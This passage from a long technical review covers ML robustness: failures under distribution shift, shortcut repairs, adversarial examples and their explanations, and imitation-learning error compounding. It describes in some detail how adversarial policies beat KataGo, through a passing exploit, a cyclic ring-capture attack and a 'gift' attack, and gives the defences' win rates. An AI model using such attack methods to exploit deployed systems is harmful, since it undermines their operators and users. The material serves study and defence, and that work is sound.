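The first term is the correlation between the models' accuracies on the training distribution and their accuracies on the weighted images. The second is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to *S*.

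A search this flexible could find correlations that arose by chance, so the researchers measured the final correlations on models not used in the selection. They also tried selecting the images with some families of networks and testing the result on entirely different ones. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the overall conclusion.

The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a reported correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. CivilComments consists of online comments, and the other datasets are made up of images.

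| Dataset | Size of new set | Correlation, whole set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
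| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking case is the chest X-rays, where models must decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality and the new images come from a hospital system that supplied none of the training data. For a subset of 50,000 images, 70% of the total, the correlation is as low as −0.83. The result is much weaker for PACS and hospital 5. The rank correlation stays positive for both, so those reversals may depend on a minority of the models.

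Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation in most cases. On small sets of the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, so general difficulty does not seem to explain the reversals. But wrong labels could explain some of them, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabeled X-ray and be marked wrong. Shortcuts are therefore a plausible cause of the reversals but not the only possible one.

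Salaudeen and colleagues describe the subsets as coherent, meaning their members have something recognisable in common. In the wildlife photographs, the images left out, such as one of a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, tended to resemble the training data. The selected images included infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden animals. In the X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of a selected subset and 61% of the whole set, a real but modest difference. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance. AI models used to describe what the selected images shared did not give consistent results.

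The reversal did not appear in image-text models that had no specific training on these tasks. For the five image datasets, these models' accuracy on the training distribution correlated with their accuracy on the selected images, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness. Both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data, since many of the datasets are public.

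Both findings can be true because they concern different quantities. The model with the best ordinary score will often have the best average result after a shift. The same model can also give the worst result for a large group of patients, and the average would not show this.

### Wildlife cameras and misplaced confidence

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, a perspective article in *PLOS Biology*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) draw on other people's experiments to argue that test scores in their field are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The largest loss they report comes from a 2020 study of a network that identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Its training set was large and diverse by most engineers' standards, with over three million images from 18 studies across the United States. The network was right about 97% of the time on images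 like these, but in the worst of several results, its accuracy fell to 36% on other datasets from the same region.

They also cite models that estimate the posture of birds in flocks, where those with the best standard scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked them by hand. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most, and perhaps all, current measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. The correlations that Miller and colleagues found count against so broad a claim, because standard scores often identify the better model even when they don't indicate how well it will perform. Either way, the article is right that researchers should publish their test images and that users should try a model on their own data before relying on it.

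A loss of accuracy is more dangerous when a model's confidence stays high. GeekWeek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, a Polish news report on the article, quotes Murray as warning that a wildlife system can work badly and still appear very confident in its conclusions. The article contains no measurements of confidence, but the cow example shows how the problem can arise.

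Suppose the cow classifier reports the probability that its answer is right, and that these probabilities are perfectly accurate on the training distribution. It is 99.4% confident when the background and shape agree and 67.9% confident when they disagree. Its average confidence on the training distribution is 95%, the same as its accuracy. In the new region the features disagree much more often, so its average confidence falls to about 74%, while its accuracy falls to 10%. An engineer would notice the fall in confidence but might expect an accuracy of 74%.

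Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new data without the correct answers. Some use the model's confidence directly. One of these sets a confidence threshold using familiar data, then predicts that accuracy will equal the share of new examples above it. Others check whether different models agree, or whether a model gives the same answer for slightly altered copies of an input. Across 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets, most of the methods worked well on artificial corruptions such as added noise but generally failed on natural shifts such as a new camera location or a different group of people. Earlier studies had mostly tested such methods on artificial corruptions, which made them look more dependable than they are.

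### Model or records: the Epic sepsis case

Hospitals provide many examples of shortcuts. Delzer and Bender mention a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markings that differed between hospitals. The markings helped to predict pneumonia because it was more common at some of the hospitals than at others. The model is fairly clearly at fault in a case like this, but fault can be harder to determine when the model receives poor information.

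Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells a model that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported that the model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and produced many false alarms.

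Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, blames the records. He writes that staff entered test results and vital signs late or in fields the model could not read, and that a clinician using the same records would have had the same poor information. On this view, the hospital would do better to fix its record-keeping than to replace the model.

This defence is incomplete. Late and untidy entries are normal in a busy hospital, and a sepsis model has to work with them. If Epic developed the model on more complete records, the difference between those records and Michigan's was a distribution shift, and the model was brittle under it. Santoro himself counts failure on inputs unlike the training data as a fault of the system, so his two categories overlap here. A clinician can also go beyond the records by examining the patient or asking a nurse about a missing result.

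Comparing Epic's model with clinicians or a rival model on exactly the same records could help settle the question. If the others detected many more of the cases, the main fault would lie with Epic's model, but if nobody could detect them, it would lie with the records. Santoro's essay is an opinion piece and offers no such comparison, so it argues for his diagnosis but does not establish it.

### Repairing a model that uses a shortcut

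When engineers know what the shortcut is, they can group the training examples by both label and shortcut. The cow example has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, together making up 5% of the training photographs.

The simplest repair is to give each group equal weight in the loss. The background then agrees with the label only half the time, so the best classifier follows the shape. A stricter method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

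min over *f* of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *n*_g is the number of examples in group *g*, and the sum covers only those examples. In practice, the method raises the weight of a group while its loss is high. A large network can still memorise the few minority examples, making the method ineffective, so engineers usually limit how closely the network can fit them.

Deep feature reweighting takes less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. Engineers who use it assume that the earlier layers have already learned to detect the animal's shape and that the last layer merely gives the background too much weight.

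Delzer and Bender tested these two methods and three others in difficult conditions. For four of their five image tasks, they built two versions of the data, each with a strong shortcut and only 800 training images, including eight from each minority group. The fifth task, recognising types of ovarian follicle, used a medical dataset with its own shortcut and more examples in its smallest group.

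In one task, the network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background served as the shortcut. Before any repair, the network scored 97.5% on held-out images with the same shortcut, but only 51.1%, little better than guessing, on a test set with equal numbers of images from every group.

The other three methods use tools for explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it, and RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters training images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the object itself has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

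The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged so that each group counts equally. The square, smile and hair columns are for the versions with two minority groups. The last column is the mean over all nine datasets.

| Method | Square | Smile (watermark) | Blond hair (gender) | Follicles (size) | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% | 57.5% | 73.1% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
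| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Instead of a human expert, its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, and Bender led the earlier work that introduced the method. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training set, which the networks had often memorised. The loss was then close to zero, so retraining changed very little. Retraining did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

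All the methods except CFKD also need to know which group each image belongs to. In the results above, the researchers supplied the correct groups. They then tried to identify the groups automatically, by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced the network's answers. This worked well for the simple squares but failed completely for blond hair, where the clusters often reflected the colour of the background instead of gender. In one set of tissue images, the clusters reflected a black bar that happened to be in some of them.

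*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* found that a network can do worse on one group even when the data are balanced across groups and contain no obvious shortcut, because that group's examples are more complex for the network to learn.

The small minority groups also made it hard to choose between repaired models. Engineers normally train many versions with different settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which consists of examples held back for this purpose. If the validation set contains the same shortcut, ordinary accuracy tends to rank models that rely on it higher. Averaging the accuracies of the groups avoids this, but each minority group in Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two images. A model's accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

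With so few images, the version with the best score may just be lucky. Suppose 20 versions of a model each classify only 30% of a minority group correctly. Each has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If their errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which lowers this figure, but the score is still very weak evidence of how accurate any version is on the group.

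Delzer and Bender saw signs of this in their results. Group DRO sometimes did better with the imperfect automatic groups than with the correct ones, reaching 59.6% instead of 56.3% on the smile task. They attribute such reversals mainly to unreliable model selection. If a model is right half the time on a group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 35 percentage points with two images and five with 100. In the versions with two minority groups, each group made up 1% of the data, so engineers would have to collect about 10,000 images to get 100 from one of them.

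## Failures caused by small deliberate changes to the input

Even under familiar conditions, a classifier can fail if somebody deliberately alters an image in a way that makes little difference to a person. For example, engineers at the University of Iowa (2026) changed the pixels of a photograph of a giant panda so that a model labelled it a bubble, although people can still easily see the panda.

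### How small changes add up

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With *d* inputs, its score is

*w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d

Suppose a linear classifier answers "panda" when its score is above zero, and an attacker may change each input by at most *e*. The attacker can reduce the score most by lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one. The score then falls by *e* Σ|*w*ᵢ|, which grows with the number of inputs.

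A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a model 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a separate brightness for red, green and blue. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker changes each brightness by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Nobody would see the changes, but together they move the score by about 5.9. If the brightnesses vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the scores of ordinary photographs centre on zero, those scores have a standard deviation of only about 1. The attacker can therefore flip the answer for almost any photograph.

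In a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the same attack moves the score by only 0.03, less than half the standard deviation of 0.07. The attack's effect grows in proportion to *d*, while the ordinary variation in scores grows in proportion to √*d*. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar brightness, so these figures only illustrate the principle.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each brightness in the colour photograph goes up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.015, which is 388 (√*d*) times less than under attack. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives a similar gap for linear classifiers in general.

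A neural network is not linear, but an attacker with a copy of it can calculate how a tiny change in each input would affect the score, then use these rates in place of a linear model's weights. Adversarial examples made for one network also often fool others. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) notes that they transferred between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on separate parts of the data.

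### Three explanations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like the linear classifier above. If so, vulnerability should increase with the number of inputs, and strongly non-linear networks should be harder to fool. They reported some evidence for the second prediction.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) object in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that this explains too little. Almost every classifier, including the best possible one for a task, withstands random changes better than deliberate ones, so this difference can't explain why neural networks are so much easier to fool than they need to be.

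Ilyas and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data and proposed that images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. A network trained only for accuracy tends to learn these patterns because they improve its accuracy, and an attacker can change them without changing what a person sees. Unlike shortcuts, they still predict the label on new images unless someone tampers with them.

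In their main experiment, they took a picture of a dog, for instance, altered it slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network only on images altered in this way. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified many unaltered images correctly. It could not have learned to do this from the visible animals, so the slight alterations must have contained information about real cats. This also helps to explain why the same adversarial example fools different networks, since they can all learn the same faint patterns from similar data.

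A third explanation is that networks compress their inputs too much. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) proposed an early version, noting that a typical classifier of handwritten digits reduces 784 pixels to ten scores. Gao and colleagues developed the idea by comparing networks with the best possible classifier.

In a small invented example, class A contains the points (13, 1) and (−7, 1), and class B contains (7, −1) and (−13, −1). The second number always identifies the class, so a network can be perfectly accurate by using it alone. An attacker can flip that network's answer by changing the second number by slightly more than 1. A classifier that chose the class of the nearest known point would be harder to fool. The closest points from opposite classes, such as (13, 1) and (7, −1), are 6.3 apart, so the attacker would have to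 move the input by about 3.2. The network is easier to fool because it ignores the first number, which accounts for most of the distance between these points.

Gao and colleagues prove that this disadvantage can grow with the number of inputs, *d*. For certain kinds of random data, the nearest-point classifier withstands changes of a size proportional to √*d*, while a change of fixed size is enough to change the network's answer, however large *d* is. In their tests on non-linear networks with 17 inputs, a change about 15% as large as the nearest-point classifier could withstand was enough to change the network's answer, close to what the theory predicted.

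The evidence from real images is less direct, because nobody knows what the best possible classifier would be. For handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues erased part of a 7 until the network classified it as a 1. They used half the distance between the original and altered images to estimate how large a change the best possible classifier should withstand.

The three explanations mostly answer different questions, and they can all be partly right. Near-linearity explains how tiny changes add up, the faint patterns explain what the changes contain, and compression explains why a network tolerates less change than a better classifier would. However, compression and near-linearity overlap. In the small example, the network that uses only the second number is a linear classifier, and no other linear classifier could withstand a larger change. The theorem about non-linear networks assumes they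 are close to linear near a given input.

Researchers disagree about how much of the fragility comes from the training data. If the data were the whole cause, removing the faint patterns from the training images should produce a robust network. Gao and colleagues cite later work in which networks trained on supposedly robust features were still easy to fool with stronger attacks. They also argue that a fragile pattern may be one part of a robust feature, so removing it could do harm. In the University of Iowa's announcement that the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations had accepted the paper, Lu says that fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data". This claim is more modest than the paper's title and better supported, because the theorems cover only simplified data and networks.

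### Training on altered inputs

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on altered inputs with the correct answers. For *n* training examples, they minimise

(1/*n*) Σ max over δ of ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*ᵢ)

where δ is any change within an agreed limit, such as 1/255 per input. At each step, an attack program searches for the change that gives the largest loss, and training then adjusts the model to handle it. The search makes training much slower.

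Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. This would follow from the faint-pattern explanation, because a model that stops using a fragile but informative pattern has less information to use. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured this effect in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, while accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from about 96% to 94.5%. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against the improved network, it found a different weakness.

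The losses have been larger for photographs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, collected figures for the leading defences of 2022. One defence, DiffPure, uses an image-generating model to clean up each picture before classifying it. It correctly classified 74% of unaltered pictures from ImageNet, compared with 91% for the best undefended classifier. Its accuracy fell to 43% when an attacker could change each brightness value by up to 4/255 of the full range. Another defence, DensePure, came with a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain size. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 84%, which undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier.

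These defences also protect mainly against the kinds of change their designers planned for. The essay cites evidence that making a classifier more robust to small pixel changes can make it less robust to rotations and similar distortions. But greater capability can sometimes help. The essay notes, for example, that pretraining makes image classifiers harder to fool.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether great skill makes an AI system robust. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. An attacker can change the program's input only by making legal moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go has no fundamental conflict between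 ordinary performance and robustness.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

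Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

They then trained a new attacker against this version, and it found a more serious weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this "cyclic" attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and human amateurs could beat it.

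One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Whether a group of stones can survive depends largely on the empty points it encloses. A rule of thumb for judging those points works for ordinary groups but fails when a group forms a loop. Loops are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and gets the wrong answer. Wu says people can make the same mistake at first but usually learn the exception quickly. On this account, the weakness is another case where the training data don't determine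 how a system behaves in rare situations.

KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further and it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern with later versions of KataGo. They also discovered a "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

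They tried two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's usual network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table gives results from both teams, with one figure from *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the later work. KataGo is already superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move.

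| KataGo version | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of this training | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of this training | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
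| December 2023, more of this training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more of this training | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

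The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows are not a strict ranking of the defences, but no version was safe against every new attacker. Training the new attacker against the nine-round version took less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. The variations that fooled KataGo were also slight by human standards. Tseng and colleagues note that a person who can defend against one cyclic attack has no particular difficulty with the others.

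Each defence still worked against attacks it had already encountered and took little computation. New attacks usually took more computation or worked less well when KataGo searched further. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but the attacks are hard to find. In their nine rounds, finding them took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

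The transformer's defeat suggests that the usual network design was not the cause, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design might resist the attack. They suspect the cause is training a system only on games against itself. KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but this is a claim about general strength, not a test against cyclic attacks. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying research problem unsolved.

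The Go results are strong evidence that superhuman skill is not enough to make an AI system robust. They are weaker evidence about other AI systems, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Worst cases and ordinary use

A successful attack is weak evidence of how often a system fails when nobody is attacking it. In the photograph example, random noise would almost never have the same effect as the attacker's changes. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo widely since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

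Suppose, with invented numbers, that KataGo misjudges one in a million of the positions that arise in ordinary play, and that a game has 250 positions. An ordinary player would see a mistake about once in 4,000 games, while an attacker who knows how to reach such positions could cause one in nearly every game. Extra training that corrected 99% of the mistakes would help the ordinary player a great deal, but an attacker might soon find one of the remaining mistakes.

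A long record of good performance is therefore weak evidence of security. Security depends more on whether anyone has a reason to search for failures, how much access they have to the system, and whether its operators can correct it once an attack begins. Wang and colleagues trained their attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo, and a system that its operators keep updating could be harder to exploit. Training one AI system to score well according to another can also expose weaknesses in the second system, even without a human attacker. A later section considers whether strong optimisation would find such errors in learned goals.

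Attacks can still reveal gaps in ordinary competence. The cyclic positions show that KataGo had not learned a general rule about when stones are safe, even though it played well enough to beat any human. A user who reached such a position by chance would get the same wrong assessment, with the same high confidence. The attack doesn't measure how often that happens, so researchers would have to check KataGo's judgement on a representative sample of positions from ordinary games.

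## How errors compound when a system copies an expert

The attackers in the Go experiments had to steer KataGo into positions it misjudged. A system that acts over many steps can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. Imitation learning is especially prone to this because its training examples come from an expert who rarely makes those mistakes.

Behaviour cloning, as described earlier, trains a function to predict the expert's action *a* from the situation *s*. Researchers call this function a policy, *f*. Over *N* recorded steps, training minimises the fraction on which the policy and the expert disagree,

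(1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*s*ᵢ) ≠ *a*ᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. In practice, engineers usually minimise a smoother loss with the same purpose.

An ordinary test measures the policy's error rate, *e*, by taking the same average over new recordings of the expert. The policy's error rate can be much higher in the situations it reaches through its own actions.

### A cost that can grow with the square of the task's length

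Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell worked out how much damage this can do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates their result for a task of *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. A cloned policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²*e*.

The reasoning is short. Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it meets the same situations the expert would have met. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step *t* is therefore at most *e*ₜ, the policy's error rate on the expert's situations at that step. After that, the training examples put no limit on how badly things can go. In the worst case, every step from *t* onwards costs 1 where the expert would have paid nothing, and there are *T* − *t* + 1 such steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

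extra cost ≤ Σ *e*ₜ(*T* − *t* + 1) ≤ *T* Σ *e*ₜ = *T*²*e*

because *e* is the average of the *e*ₜ. One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil.

Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of error at each step of a 100-step task and never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Adding these chances over the 100 steps gives the expected number of steps lost, about 4.9. If each mistake lost only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be 0.1. Only 9.5% of runs go wrong, but those runs lose 51 steps on average.

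| Steps in the task | Each mistake costs one step | No recovery from the first mistake | Upper limit, *T*²*e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If the system can't recover from a mistake, lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the expected number of mistakes by 89. The growth slows for longer tasks, because the system can't make more mistakes than there are steps.

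Ross and colleagues point out that some tasks do show quadratic growth. In an example from Kääriäinen (2006), a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item, but afterwards it has to use its own last prediction. With the same error rate and length, his formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes. Language models also generate text from their own earlier output, and a later section examines whether their errors accumulate in this way.

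The bound describes the worst case, and many mistakes are easy to correct. A driver who drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb can steer back, but a cloned policy may not if the expert never drifted, because the recordings then contain no examples of steering back.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples of what the expert would do in the situations the policy actually reaches. It works as follows:

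1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the engineers record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert states the right action for each of those situations.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the policy that does best in validation.

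Early policies can make so many mistakes that they reach situations a better policy would never encounter, so engineers can let the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, where the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best.

The cost now grows more slowly because the extra cost is at most *uTe*′. Here *e*′ is the policy's error rate on the situations it reaches itself, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

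The proof uses runs in which the policy takes the first *k* actions and the expert takes the rest. Raising *k* by one changes who acts at a single step. This matters only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, and then it adds at most *u*. It takes *T* such changes to go from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the policy.

If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 3, a policy with an *e*′ of 0.001 has an extra cost of at most 0.3 over 100 steps and 3 over 1,000. But if mistakes are irreversible, expert advice about what to do next is of little use, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue with its original plan.

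The error rates *e* and *e*′ also measure different things. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *T*, DAgger produces a policy whose *e*′ is close to the lowest that any single policy in the family could achieve on all the situations collected. If the family is too limited to copy the expert across such a wide range of situations, that lowest error rate may be well above *e*.

DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, where it learned from a human expert, and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, where it learned from a planning program. But it lets a half-trained policy make mistakes, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road or in a hospital. Experts there may also not have time to label thousands of situations.

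### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

The quadratic bound made behaviour cloning look much worse than DAgger in theory, although it remained the most widely used method. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this gap came from the analysis. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that language models use in pretraining. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they found that the extra cost is at most of the order of

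*R* ln *M* / *n*

where *R* is the largest total cost a run can have, *M* is the number of policies in the family and *n* is the number of complete demonstrations. The older analysis had an additional factor of *T*.

A calculation shows why the length of a run need not matter. Consider a policy that departs from the expert at some point in at least 2% of runs. The chance that it matches the expert throughout 1,000 demonstrations is at most 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion. Even if the family contains a million policies, the chance that at least one policy this bad matches all the demonstrations is below 0.2%. A policy that matches them all will therefore almost certainly depart from the expert in fewer than 2% of new runs, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 1,000.

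The extra cost is then less than 2% of *R*. If a run is scored only as a success or failure, *R* is 1 and the length of the run makes no difference. If every step can cost 1, *R* equals *T*, and the extra cost grows linearly with *T*.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound because the two results hold different quantities fixed. The bound assumes a constant error rate per step as the task gets longer. At 0.001 per step, a policy goes wrong in 9.5% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of complete demonstrations, so longer tasks provide more examples. A policy that goes wrong in only 2% of 1,000-step runs, with mistakes spread evenly over time, must have an error rate of about 0.00002 per step.

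The result holds only if the family includes the expert's own policy and the engineers use one policy for the whole task. If they train a separate policy for each step, the number of possible combinations grows with *T*, and the additional factor of *T* comes back. An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy. Quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case when every step can add a penalty, although a condition similar to recoverability can make it linear.

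Under these conditions, DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in general. Foster and colleagues still think the observed benefits of interactive methods are probably real, and that the assumptions in existing theory are too coarse to explain them. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *BeamRider*, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results on text generation were broadly similar but less clear.

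### Continuous actions

The calculation above requires a policy that can match the expert exactly. A policy can do this when the action is a chess move or a word, but not when it is a steering angle that can take any value. With steering angles, a cloned policy is slightly wrong at every step, and how well it performs depends on whether these small errors grow or die out.

If a car's deviation from its path grows by 10% per step, one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. The deviation stays under a centimetre if it instead shrinks by 10% per step, even when the car makes a new one-millimetre error at every step.

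Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. On some tasks, every method that learns similarly simple policies from demonstrations alone can have an error in use that is exponentially larger, in *T*, than the error achievable in the situations the expert encounters.

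A policy that imitates an expert can make a stable system unstable. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Each expert's corrections work for its own system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. Any simple policy that imitates the expert well enough will therefore amplify small errors in at least one of the two systems.

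Simchowitz and colleagues built a system of this kind and tested several methods on it. Ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. Applying no control, or random control, produced larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and both eventually outperformed every learned policy. The system was designed to be difficult, so the result shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

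The following table puts the main results side by side. They reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions.

| Result | What the learner receives | Main conditions | Growth of the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Recordings of the expert | Fixed error rate per step | At most quadratic |
| DAgger, from Ross and colleagues | Expert labels for situations the learner reaches | Mistakes are cheap to undo | Linear |
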